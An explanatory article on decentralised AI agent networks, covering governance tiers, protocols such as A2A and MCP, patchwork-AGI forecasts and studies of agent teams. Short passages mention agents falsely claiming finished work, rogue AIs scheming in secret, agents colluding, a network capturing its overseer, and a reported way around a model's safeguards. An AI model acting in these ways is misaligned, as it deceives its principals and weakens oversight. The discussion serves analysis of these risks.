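# Decentralised AI networks: how independent agents cooperate and who governs them

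## What a decentralised AI network is

A decentralised AI network is a group of AI systems that belong to independent parties and work together, with no single party able to direct them all. The parties may be companies, public bodies or individuals. Their systems exchange messages, hand each other tasks and sometimes pay each other. They follow a protocol, a shared set of rules that lets independently built systems interact. With most AI products, by contrast, one company trains the model, controls the computers it runs on and decides what it may do.

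The working parts of such a network are agents, which are AI systems that plan a step, act through software tools, observe the result and repeat, with limited human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Gradient Institute for the Australian government, uses this loop to distinguish an agent from a language model that answers one question and stops. In an agent, ordinary software turns the language model's text into actions, such as a web search or a payment, and feeds the outcome back to the model.

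An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. A multi-agent system has two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge. They can do this by sending direct messages or just by editing the same calendar or file.

### One task, three owners

A business trip shows how these parts fit together. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chat assistant to book a flight and two nights in a hotel near the venue for a conference in Sydney next week. In their version, one company owns all the agents. Suppose instead that the assistant belongs to the company, a booking agent to a travel agency, and a reservations agent to a hotel.

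The assistant looks up the conference's dates and address on the web, then sends a request to the travel agency's booking agent. If the request is a plain sentence, it may leave out the departure airport and the seat class. The booking agent then fills the gaps with the usual choices, which in the original example produces a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the protocol requires a form with a field for each item, the booking can't proceed until the assistant has asked the contractor for the missing details. Next the booking agent asks the hotel's agent for a room, the two agree on a price, and the confirmation passes back along the chain to the contractor.

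With a single owner, an engineer could read the whole exchange, find the mistake and correct any of the agents. Here each owner has a log of only its own part. The form also helps less than it did, because the three firms may interpret the same field differently. For example, "authorised" might mean that a manager approved the trip or that somebody approved the payment. Once the hotel has taken a binding booking, the company cannot undo it alone and has to ask the hotel or rely on a contract. This small system is a decentralised network because none of the three owners can give orders to another owner's agents.

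### Four things "decentralised" can mean

Engineers and researchers use "decentralised" for quite different properties. According to *Defining Decentralization* (2026), the word describes the pattern of connections in the classic account of communication networks, while machine-learning researchers often infer decentralisation from where the data is held or where training happens. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports many competing definitions and metrics in the blockchain field alone.

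In an influential 2017 essay, which also appears as FEE's *What Does Decentralization Really Mean*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin separated three axes of decentralisation: how many computers make up a system, how many people or organisations control those computers, and whether the system's interface and data behave as one object or as many. Jonak, an analyst at a University of Warsaw laboratory, made a small change when summarising the scheme, extending control to the system's logic as well as its hardware. This is useful because the people who own the computers need not be the people who can rewrite the software.

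For networks of agents, it helps to ask separately who runs the machines, who owns the models, who may join, and who can change the rules.

Computers at many sites can still be under one organisation's control. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) therefore proposes two terms for the training of large models. Training is distributed when one coordinator runs computers at several distant sites. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was trained this way, and the company could have stopped the run on its own. Training is decentralised when many contributors supply the computers and nobody coordinates them centrally, as with INTELLECT-1, from the startup Prime Intellect. The paper also reports that most decentralised networks still send model updates through one server or rely on one organisation to assign the work, and that no training protocol was fully decentralised in mid-2025.

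Ownership of the models is a separate matter. It is spread widely on SingularityNET, which *A Survey of Decentralized Physical Infrastructure Network, Research Directions, and Open Challenges* (2026) describes as a blockchain marketplace where developers publish and sell their own AI services. But a thousand people can each run a personal agent on a laptop while all the agents send their questions to the same company's model. Reid and colleagues expect something close to this, because independent organisations are likely to buy from the same few commercial providers. An organisation usually cannot see which model is behind the agent it is dealing with.

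An open, or permissionless, network is one that anyone may join without approval. The leading example is Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants for AI work. Its founding document, quoted in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), describes the participants who do the work as people "who can exist globally and anonymously". Many other networks have many independent members but restrict who can join. In 2025, for example, the payments network Swift ran a trial in which 13 banks improved fraud detection together by sharing patterns without sharing their customer data.

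The remaining power is the power to change the rules, including how the network pays people, whom it excludes and what its software does. Some blockchain communities make these decisions by vote. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes decentralised autonomous organisations, groups whose members hold digital tokens and vote on roles and technical upgrades in proportion to their holdings. A few members can still hold most of the power in a large group, since a member with a thousand tokens outvotes a hundred members with one each.

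### Decentralised in one respect, centralised in another

Anyone can join Bittensor from anywhere, using their own machines, but control of the protocol is centralised. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, a page of the project's documentation, the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network, has three cryptographic keys, and changes to the protocol require two of them. In mid-2026 participants had no on-chain vote. The developers called this a "centralized model" that was useful for getting started, in an early-2026 version of the Bittensor developer documentation. They have designed a replacement with wider voting, but Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated in August, still listed it as not deployed.

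After attackers exploited a weakness in third-party software around Bittensor, the team intervened to protect users. *SoK* (2024), a survey of blockchain-based AI, observed that the intervention also revealed how much central control the team held. It is hard to fault the team for acting, but any participant who had joined because they believed no one was in charge learned that they were mistaken.

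The same thing happened more slowly to the internet. Its basic protocol is decentralised and neutral, as *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out, but the services built on it gradually became concentrated in a few large companies because central services were quicker to build and easier to adopt. Centralised infrastructure can also be combined with shared governance. For example, a cooperative might keep its agents on one rented server and still let every member vote on the rules.

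The number of participants is therefore a poor measure of how decentralised a network is. A network with ten thousand machines and three keyholders is decentralised enough to survive a power cut, but not to resist capture, where a few participants gain lasting control over what everyone depends on.

### Shared goals and different goals

Separate owners often, but not always, want different things. The 13 banks in the Swift trial compete for customers but wanted the same result on fraud. The company and the hotel in the travel example both want the booking to go through but disagree about the price. Researchers call this a mixed-motive situation, which the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* defines as one that combines individual interests with possible group benefits from cooperation.

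Agents have heterogeneous values when they or their principals want different things. Two copies of the same model have heterogeneous values if one works for a buyer and the other for a seller. This is separate from a difference in skills, since a team in which one agent writes code, another tests it and another drafts the manual can share a single goal.

When agents share a goal, failures come mainly from misunderstanding and error, and better forms, clearer instructions and more checking all help. When their goals diverge, an agent may have a reason to misstate its position, for instance by claiming to have finished a job that it has not. Reid and colleagues add that even if every agent carries out its task exactly as its principal specified, the group can still produce a result that none of the principals wanted, such as the depletion of a shared resource.

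Companies are starting to use agents in dealings between parties with different goals, but so far only one side uses them. The retailer Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within limits that Walmart sets, while people still negotiate for the suppliers.

### Three tiers of governance

When no single party can direct every agent, the rules the parties share matter a great deal. Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents that meet.

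Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. An example is a company's in-house team of agents that sort support tickets, reset passwords and pass harder cases to one another. The company knows where each agent came from, can read every log and can switch off the whole system. This is a multi-agent system but not a decentralised network, however many agents it contains.

Federated governance covers agents from several organisations that have all accepted one framework. Its contractual part sets out what members owe each other and how they resolve disputes, and its technical part includes message formats and identity checks. International aviation works this way, so a flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine even though it involves two national regulators. A shared marketplace also falls in this tier. Retailers on Amazon's marketplace, where Amazon sets the terms, already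 use automated systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors. Members trust one another because there is an intermediary between them. Ownership of the agents is spread out, but power over the rules is not, unless the members negotiate the framework among themselves.

The open internet belongs to the tier of open environments, where agents have no common authority and may not know whom the other agents work for. Reid and colleagues advise organisations in this tier to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. An organisation can restrict its own agent to a narrow job, or join others in adopting voluntary standards. Such standards are a form of polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities make rules within one domain.

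A system can change tier without anyone redesigning it. For example, a shop may build a service agent to talk to human customers and treat it as an internal system. If a customer then sends their own agent to argue about a refund, the shop has an unknown counterparty inside its system. The tiers measure how many rules the agents share, not how hard it is to join. Bittensor is harder to classify. Its common framework suggests federated governance, but its anonymous membership creates much of the uncertainty of an open environment.

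In mid-2026, most business use was still in the first tier. Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and startups, and found that many organisations had several agents but very few had deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding tools, in which one agent hands parts of a job to others. These findings cover only a selection of mostly cautious firms at one point in time.

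### A short history

Researchers began studying groups of cooperating programs in the mid-1970s, under the name distributed artificial intelligence, and held workshops on the subject in the United States from 1978 to 1994. Some split one problem among many programs and combined the answers, while others studied programs that each had their own goals. In a typical scheme, a program that needed help sent out a request, programs able to do the work replied with a price, and the parties agreed a contract. Designers had to fix the format of these messages in advance. Agents that use language models can pass work to one another in ordinary sentences. This makes it far easier to connect agents that weren't designed to work together, but also easier for them to misinterpret each other's messages, as the travel example showed.

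Debate about very advanced AI developed separately, and participants usually pictured a single mind pursuing a single set of goals. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) instead proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a growing collection of systems that perform particular tasks, including developing new services. Agents are one type of product in this model, and progress comes from research spread across many systems instead of from one opaque agent that improves itself. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that the model fitted the age of language models quite well, though the technology had taken a course that the original report had not anticipated. The proposal concerns how abilities are organised more than who owns them. One company could in principle run every service, and a chapter of the report sets out the advantages of centralised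 learning, using self-driving cars that pool their experience as an example.

Blockchain developers took up the question of ownership. A blockchain is a record that many computers keep jointly, so no single operator can secretly alter it. It can also carry payments between strangers. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel founded SingularityNET to build a market for AI services on a blockchain. Bittensor followed, with an explicit comparison to Bitcoin and rewards for useful AI work.

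Personal agents brought the subject to a much larger public in 2026. Reid and colleagues trace the change to OpenClaw, open-source software that appeared in January and quickly became the fastest-growing project on the code-sharing site GitHub. Its users' agents checked in to flights, dealt with customer-service systems and managed personal accounts, and they were not limited to a list of approved counterparties. OpenClaw spread quickly partly because private users need no permission from a risk department. Hermes, a similar open-source agent, came out in March, and Microsoft built a version for organisations, Scout, on OpenClaw's technology. Also in January, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things and lets the shop and the banks see that an agent made the purchase.

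Agents also gained places to meet. On Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, they post for one another. In AI Village, a long-running project by the organisation Sage, the operators asked a group of agents to contact agents elsewhere. The agents set up a public GitHub page as a contact point, wrote files there for other machines to read, and listed themselves in online directories of agents.

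## Why some researchers want AI built as a network

OpenClaw's users wanted help with everyday errands, and their agents ended up dealing with other agents as a result. Several researchers had already argued that very capable AI would arise in much this way, from many systems working together, and some of them think developers should aim for that. They reject a familiar picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which one company builds a single system that can do any task people routinely do.

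### A patchwork of lesser agents

The most detailed forecast is in *Distributional AGI Safety* by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025). The five researchers, all at Google DeepMind, hold that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents with complementary skills and tools. The group would have general intelligence even though no single agent in it did.

Their argument starts with the uneven abilities of AI systems. A model may reason at doctoral level about a hard problem and then make an embarrassing mistake on an easy one. Turning a model into an agent tends to make its abilities more uneven, because developers write the surrounding software, or scaffolding, for one field, and it can make the agent worse at other tasks. Agents therefore end up as specialists, and protocols such as Agent2Agent let them find each other and hand over work. Firms have a reason to use specialists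 because frontier models, the most capable available, cost too much for most jobs.

For example, four agents can together produce a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. One agent accepts the assignment and splits it up. It asks a second agent to search for market news and company filings, a third to extract figures such as revenue and net income, and a fourth to run code that finds the trends. The first agent then writes the summary.

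Nobody has to design the whole network. Its abilities might grow slowly as skills accumulate, or jump when somebody introduces a program that is much better at routing tasks to the right agent. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI could even form without a central coordinator, with agents buying skills from each other. People could also be part of it. The researchers count the result as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense if the agents set the goals and hire humans only for narrow or physical jobs.

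How soon this happens depends on how cheaply firms can replace human work with agents' work. Firms that adopted electricity and computers had to reorganise first, and their measured productivity fell before it rose. The network will stay sparse if connecting an agent remains expensive, but if common standards cut the cost to almost nothing, it could become dense before anyone has built safeguards for it.

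A patchwork would have no launch date, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for a network that routinely solves tasks no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that the best coalitions of agents complete and how often new collaborations produce new kinds of ability. They could also map which agents deal with each other and look for stable, tightly connected clusters. If the change is continuous, growth rates may be more informative than any threshold.

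These criteria would be hard to apply. The paper gives no number for how wide the range must be. Anyone applying the criteria would also need to see the whole network, but in the travel example each firm had a log of only its own part.

A single model may also have reached AGI before any network did. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither of them gave a definition or a test. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must work out the goals of unfamiliar environments without written instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. The gap supports the point about scaffolding,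 because the same model did far better with different software. But Astra is still one model from one company, so if Huang and Brockman are right, the patchwork hypothesis is wrong that AGI would first emerge from a network.

### Intelligence as a social product

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) use history to reach a similar forecast. They call the idea of a single giant, self-improving mind "almost certainly wrong". In their account, every earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with group size, language let each generation build on the last, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the economy, but the system still worked. Language models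 continue the series because developers train them on the record of human communication.

The history is persuasive about people but a weaker guide to machines. To do more, humans had little choice but to organise more people, because they could not enlarge their brains, whereas developers can enlarge a model.

Evans and colleagues, whose essay also appeared in *Science*, offer more direct evidence. Two of them took part in a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reasoning models that write out their working before they answer. The working resembled a debate, with the models questioning and correcting their own reasoning from different perspectives. When the researchers prompted and amplified this behaviour, they found that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. When developers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models' working also became more conversational.

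This is an odd basis for arguing for networks, because if one model can hold the debate inside itself, there is less need for many agents, let alone many owners. Evans and colleagues answer that a reasoning model produces only a single conversation, whereas effective groups have hierarchy, specialists and organised disagreement. They imagine an agent that starts a group of copies of itself to discuss a hard problem, and lets any copy that gets stuck start its own group.

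Developers usually align a model, meaning they make it behave as intended, by having people rate its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. Their main recommendation is "institutional alignment", in which agents fill roles with fixed duties and limits, as people do in courts and markets. A court works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury may do, whoever holds the post.

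Some of the roles would exist to check others. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine whether the government's risk assessments meet constitutional standards. Companies' systems would also check the government's, and humans would fill some of the roles. Without AI of its own, in the essay's example, a financial regulator would send business graduates with spreadsheets to catch collusion among AI-assisted trading firms.

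In September, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) extended this idea in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*. They expect the intelligence of such networks to lie mostly in the rules, precedents and feedback that connect the agents, and they argue that performance does not depend directly on whether a person, an AI or a mixed group fills a role. Neely (2026), a consultant responding in *Agent networks*, agrees about the quality of the work but argues that a named person must be accountable for the whole system, whoever or whatever fills the roles.

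The court comparison also leaves out that it matters who fills each role, which is why a judge steps aside when a relative is a party to the case. If one company's model served as judge, lawyer and jury, all three would have the same training errors, even though their roles were formally separate.

### Services, markets and shared models

Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (2019) proposes a growing collection of task-specific systems. Drexler reasons that research and development consists of tasks such as proposing a design, testing it and comparing the results. Developers can automate these one at a time, and each automated task speeds up work on the next service. Each service has a bounded job with limited time and resources, so Drexler sees little reason for it to seek power beyond that job. People can also compare the outputs of systems with different training, which makes it harder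 for the systems to collude. The popularity of OpenClaw's wide-ranging agents counts against the assumption that each system will have a bounded job.

In a 2019 paper with Montes, Goertzel argued that a few very large companies dominate AI and run it in the interests of their own stakeholders, while smaller businesses lack the means to build their own AI. Goertzel's remedy is SingularityNET, a market that nobody owns, in which one AI service can pay another for part of a job. Goertzel hopes that general intelligence will eventually emerge from these exchanges, in which case no company or government would own it. People still have to write the market's software and decide how buyers find sellers, so the proposal raises the question of how much control those people have.

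The Gaia Network, in development since 2018, is a design for sharing knowledge that resembles the web, with models of cause and effect in place of pages. Each agent maintains a model of one part of the world, such as a particular farm. It observes the farm, updates the model and recommends actions. Other agents can ask it what would happen if the farmer changed something. Several models of the same subject can coexist, and users pick the one that predicts best. Agents measure the value of knowledge in a common unit, free energy, a statistical measure that falls as a model accounts better for the observations.

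Gaia's designers present it as a more practical version of the Open Agency Architecture, a plan to build a detailed simulation of the world and use it to prove that an AI avoids catastrophic outcomes. Gaia requires no such proofs. Its designers expect false models to lose influence as observations contradict them. The network never deletes what it has learned, so bad entries only add noise, and agents can later give them less weight. The designers also expect rogue AIs to have fewer opportunities to scheme in secret if much of the economy runs through a transparent network.

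The designers call this a heuristic argument, and they were still looking for direct evidence when they wrote their early account of it. One step is circular, because agents filter out bad models with the help of trust models, which are also entries in the network. Someone who can flood Gaia with false models of farms can presumably also flood it with false models of who is trustworthy.

In *The Agent Network*, van der Schaar proposes shared infrastructure for millions of agents that belong to different people and institutions. It has four layers. Agents use the first to find and authenticate each other, the second to negotiate and form coalitions, and the third to carry out joint work. The fourth, the governance layer, handles disputes, intellectual property and compliance. The infrastructure supplies only protocols, and the agents and their owners do all the learning and decision-making.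 Van der Schaar wants a single common network, although private ones may exist beside it. A common network makes it easier for any two agents to deal with each other, but it also gives whoever runs the governance layer influence over all the agents.

### Many agents do not require many owners

Some of these writers predict that AI will form a network, while others recommend building it as one. Tomašev and colleagues predict a patchwork, and mostly want safety researchers to prepare for it. *The gathering swarm* (2025), a post on Bank Underground, the Bank of England's staff blog, made much the same prediction four months earlier. Goertzel, van der Schaar and Gaia's designers want people to build networks. Drexler, like Evans and colleagues, expects capable AI to take this form and also thinks it offers better ways to keep AI under control.

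Some researchers take the idea seriously but don't think it is the main route. In *What comes after AGI?*, Genewein (2026) treats better coordination between agents as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability. The others are larger models with more data, new technical paradigms, and AI that improves itself.

A forecast of many agents doesn't rule out a single owner. Tomašev and colleagues mention fully automated firms as one form a group of agents might take, and nothing in their definition stops a company from running the whole patchwork in its own data centres. Something like this has already happened inside one company. The introduction to Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) notes that many people credit a large swarm of agents with OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations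 of fluid flow. The case for spreading out ownership therefore needs further arguments, and the proposals contain four.

### Dispersed knowledge

Economists have long argued that no central planner can know what millions of people know about their own circumstances, and that prices let those people coordinate without pooling all their knowledge. Tomašev and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents. A farmer knows which field floods, and hospital staff know which machine keeps breaking down. If the farm and the hospital each have their own agent, the agents can use that knowledge when they bargain, while other agents see only their offers.

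But a single strong model could read the farmer's records. Connecting a central model to private data is no longer much of a technical problem, though the data's owners still have to consent. The banks in the Swift trial kept their customer data to themselves, so a central model that needed it would not have worked. The argument therefore supports leaving data and decisions with the people concerned, but it gives little reason to have many different models.

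Many of the agents will probably run on the same few commercial models, so using many agents may add little variety. Tomašev and colleagues treat a shared base model partly as an advantage, because copies of one model are less likely to work against each other. They expect tools and scaffolding to provide enough variety, but do not measure how much they provide.

Copies of the same model can have different information but still tend to make the same errors of judgement. A copy that has read the hospital's files has information that a copy on the farm lacks. But if the model tends to misread a certain kind of contract, both copies will misread it, so asking one to check the other will not help much.

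### Cheap specialists

The economic argument is that frontier models are expensive general-purpose products that most tasks do not need. Businesses therefore buy cheaper models that are good enough, and demand grows for specialist models and for software that sends each task to the right one. Tomašev and colleagues describe AGI under these conditions as a "state of affairs", a mature economy of agents that people direct and verify.

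The case for a network of specialist models weakens as strong general models get cheaper. Tomašev and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that a custom model may still cost slightly less, but a slight saving gives firms little reason to use a network. Suppose a firm has 10,000 tasks a month and can pay $1 per task for a frontier model or 20 cents for a specialist. The specialist saves it $8,000 a month, which is worth some trouble. If both prices fall tenfold, the saving is $800, but the firm still has to find the specialist, check its work and deal with its owner. The cheaper models become, the more the argument depends on making these steps nearly free. A company that sells frontier models can also sell cheap small ones, so even a network of specialists could have few owners.

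Adding more agents may not help much either. Naam argues that extra agents mainly add speed, finishing many problems sooner, but that on harder problems the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. Naam admits that the experimental data is limited, and is writing about swarms of copies, so the argument does not settle what a more varied network could do. Giansiracusa (2026), in *AI Colonies Are Coming*, takes the opposite view, that the frontier now lies in what a colony of models can accomplish together. The Navier–Stokes result gives some support to that view, but not to the idea that the colony needs many owners.

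### Room for many values

A company that trains one model for everybody has to choose what the model will refuse and how it handles contested questions. In a network, each owner can make these choices for their own agent. Van der Schaar's agents pursue their owners' separate objectives, and Gaia lets rival models of the same subject compete. Evans and colleagues go further by proposing to build in some disagreement. They would give government systems explicit values such as transparency, equity and due process, and have them check systems with other priorities.

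A central model can also accommodate different people. Users can tell it their preferences, and a buyer and a seller can each use it to argue their side. The strongest objection from proponents of networks is that a single developer sets the limits on this and can change them. That is also true of ten thousand independent agents built on that developer's model.

A network with room for many values may still give them unequal weight. An owner with more computing power and better software can run more agents, and ones that negotiate better. Tomašev and colleagues warn that those with better systems for coordinating agents could accumulate economic advantages and widen existing inequalities. A central developer could at least choose to give every user the same model.

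### Concentrated power

On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). They were its most advanced models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and a US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department.

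The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government later allowed a select group of organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, 18 days after the order, it lifted the controls on Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) adds that OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, after a government request.

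This case is a clear example for supporters of decentralisation. A single letter to one company took away a model that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people, and the customers had no say. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but objected that this order did not come from a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

Independent agents that sent all their questions to Fable 5 would have lost access to it that same evening, however many owners they had. A network would have kept working only if its members had their own copies of the models, which is possible with open-weight models because anyone can download and run their files. Axios noted that Chinese developers were releasing open-weight models that rivalled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

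The same facts can also support keeping AI under central control. Officials and leading AI companies feared that people would use frontier models to automate sophisticated cyberattacks or speed up work on biological weapons. If that fear is justified, the ability to withdraw a model within hours is valuable. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days to detect and stop attacks. Once thousands of strangers have copied a model to their own machines, nobody can recall it, and no central operator checks their logs for attacks.

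One reply is that recalling a model achieves little when other models can do the same things, as Anthropic said of the flaws in this case. This argument holds for common abilities but fails when a model is the first to have a truly dangerous one. Evans and colleagues would rely on mutual checks, because they hold that no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. But a cyberattack may happen faster than institutions can check one another.

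Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible interactions between agents more easily than a single system's hidden reasoning. Their safeguards, though, require every agent to have a verified legal owner before it joins, so a network like Bittensor would have to give up its participants' anonymity. The safeguards also require a central body to enforce the rules, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the network itself, could gain control of it.

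## How agents divide work and whether groups outperform single agents

Proposals for networks of specialist agents assume that the agents can find each other, hand over work and combine the results without losing more than they gain. Common standards now cover much of how agents find each other and hand over work, but it is less certain that working together produces a net gain. When researchers give a team and a single model the same amount of computing, the single model often does as well or better, although teams do much better on some kinds of task.

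### From advertisement to finished report

Suppose a charity wants a report with charts of its survey results. Its agent can write the text but has no software for drawing charts, so it needs another agent's help. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) breaks this exchange into steps, which Ghumare (2026) sets out for developers in *A2A v1.0*.

The owner of a charting agent first publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists the agent's skills, the address for requests and how to log in. The card sits at a standard location on the owner's website, so any program that knows the website can read it. The charity's agent can also find the card through a registry, which is a directory of agents, or the charity can enter the card's address by hand. Other agents read the list of skills when they decide where to send work, which gives owners a reason to write it like an advertisement. A card can also be false,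 so the charity has to check who published it.

The charity's agent then sends a message with the survey figures, and the charting agent opens a task. The task has an identifier and a status, such as "working", "completed" or "rejected". If the charity's agent hasn't specified whether the charts should show counts or percentages, the charting agent can set the status to "input required" and wait for an answer. In the travel example, the booking agent could have used this status to ask for the departure airport instead of guessing, provided it noticed that the airport was missing.

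The charting agent may pass on part of the job, for instance by asking a third agent to draw a map. The charity's agent cannot see this, because it sees only the charting agent's card, the task's status and the result, not the charting agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets owners keep their methods private, but the charity may not know how many companies have handled its data.

Finally, the charity's agent combines the charts with its own text. A2A defines how agents return a finished file but not how to combine it with other work, and errors can easily occur at this stage. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of 1,902 team coding runs, includes a test in which each agent carried out one step of an eight-step calculation. The team failed all ten times over whether to round the numbers at every step or only at the end. The rounding rule fell between two agents' jobs, so neither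 was responsible for it.

### What the two main protocols do

An agent also needs access to data and software, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises that connection. In its specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), the application that contains the model connects to "servers", which are programs that offer data, tools and templates for common requests. Connecting ten AI applications to twenty databases could require 200 connectors without a common format, but only 30 adapters with one, one for each application and database. A later post from the project, Model Context Protocol (2026), introduced a formal process for adding extensions, such as one that lets a server show the user an interactive screen inside the AI application.

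MCP connects an agent to a tool, while A2A lets one agent delegate work to another. The charity's agent would send the job through A2A, and the charting agent might then open its plotting software through MCP. One program can support both protocols. The protocols need different rules because a tool runs when an agent calls it, whereas another agent may ask a question, refuse the job or choose how to do it.

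Google published A2A in April 2025 and gave it that June to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. IBM's rival protocol merged into A2A in August. By August 2026 more than 150 organisations supported A2A, and it moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP.

When agents have independent owners, no one can upgrade them all at once. A2A's first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026 with changes that made most of the previous year's guides wrong, including Ghumare's, by his own admission. An agent that still uses version 0.3 gets an error when it calls one that supports only 1.0, so the owner of the newer agent has to keep supporting both versions.

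### Central orchestrators and peer-to-peer networks

Neither protocol specifies who splits up a job. In a common design, an agent called an orchestrator receives the whole job, assigns the parts and combines the results. The orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, but the whole team and everyone who sends it work depend on that one agent.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a peer-to-peer alternative in which people's own agents find partners directly. An agent that needs help writes a short, fixed-length summary of the task and sends it to its neighbours in a group devoted to that topic. They pass it on to their own neighbours, a method called gossip. Agents that find the summary relevant fetch the full description and contact the sender. The agents then check each other's identity and past conduct, negotiate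 payment and who does what, and carry out the task. The outcome affects how much other agents trust them next time.

The researchers simulated 100 and 200 agents to compare gossip within a topic with three other ways of finding a partner: a central registry that listed everyone's skills, a distributed hash table that spread such a list over many machines, and a public broadcast that sent each request through the whole network. When all the agents stayed online, every method found a partner every time. The registry and the hash table were the fastest and used the least data, while gossip within a topic used about a third as much data as public broadcast.

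The registry did worse when agents dropped out, because it kept listing agents that had left. With 200 agents and the heaviest dropout, its success rate fell to 87.5%, while gossip still succeeded every time. A registry therefore suits a stable group of companies better than a crowd of personal agents on laptops.

This experiment tested only discovery, not whether the partners did good work, and the agent asking for help never went offline. The design also keeps some special roles. In each topic, a changing group of participants that have committed tokens decides the order of the announcements.

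### When several answers are better than one

The simplest way for a group to outperform its members is to vote. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are right:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 0.837

Exactly three of the five agents can be right in ten ways, and exactly four in five ways. The group's accuracy is about 84%, 14 points higher than any one member's.

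If all five agents make the same errors, they always give the same answer and the group stays at 70%. Real groups usually fall between full independence and identical errors. For example, if the agents answered independently on half the questions and identically on the rest, the group would score about 77%. Voting can also lower accuracy. Five independent agents that are each right 40% of the time score about 32% as a group.

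Anyone can hold a vote without a network or a conversation by asking one model the same question five times and taking the most common answer, as long as the model's answers vary. A team of agents should therefore have to outperform this simpler method, not just a single answer.

*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) identifies three conditions under which communication can add something more: the agents start with different information, they have an outside check such as a software test, or they run on different models that make different errors. If every agent starts with the same information, their messages cannot contain new evidence about the answer. Discussion may still help by giving the models more time to work, but a single model could use that time too.

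### Teams against single models

Debate among agents can look helpful or harmful depending on what it is compared with. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed an experiment by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of models and tests. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents reached 71.5%. A simple vote over the five agents' answers from before the debate reached 74.7%, so the discussion lowered the score.

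In nine published studies, teams of agents beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons, but lost their lead in 53 of these once the single model could answer several times. Across 474 comparisons with repeated answers or matched resources, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than the single model. Six of the nine studies set out to audit claims about teams sceptically, so these results do not measure how often teams fail in general.

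In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) tested questions that require several linked facts. They gave a single model and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while working towards an answer. With 1,000 tokens, the single model averaged 41.8% and the best type of team, a debate, 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens they were almost level, at 42.6% for the single model and 42.3% for the best team. Teams were well ahead only at 100 tokens, which is too few for either to reason properly.

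Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the right answer, C is everything the single model can read, and M is the messages that agents write on the basis of C, then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can leave out something useful from the original material but cannot add evidence that wasn't there. In practice, the teams tended to explore too widely and drift away from the question. On one set of 1,175 questions, the single version of Gemini 2.5 Flash was the only one to get 124 right, while a team that worked step by step was the only one to get 72 right.

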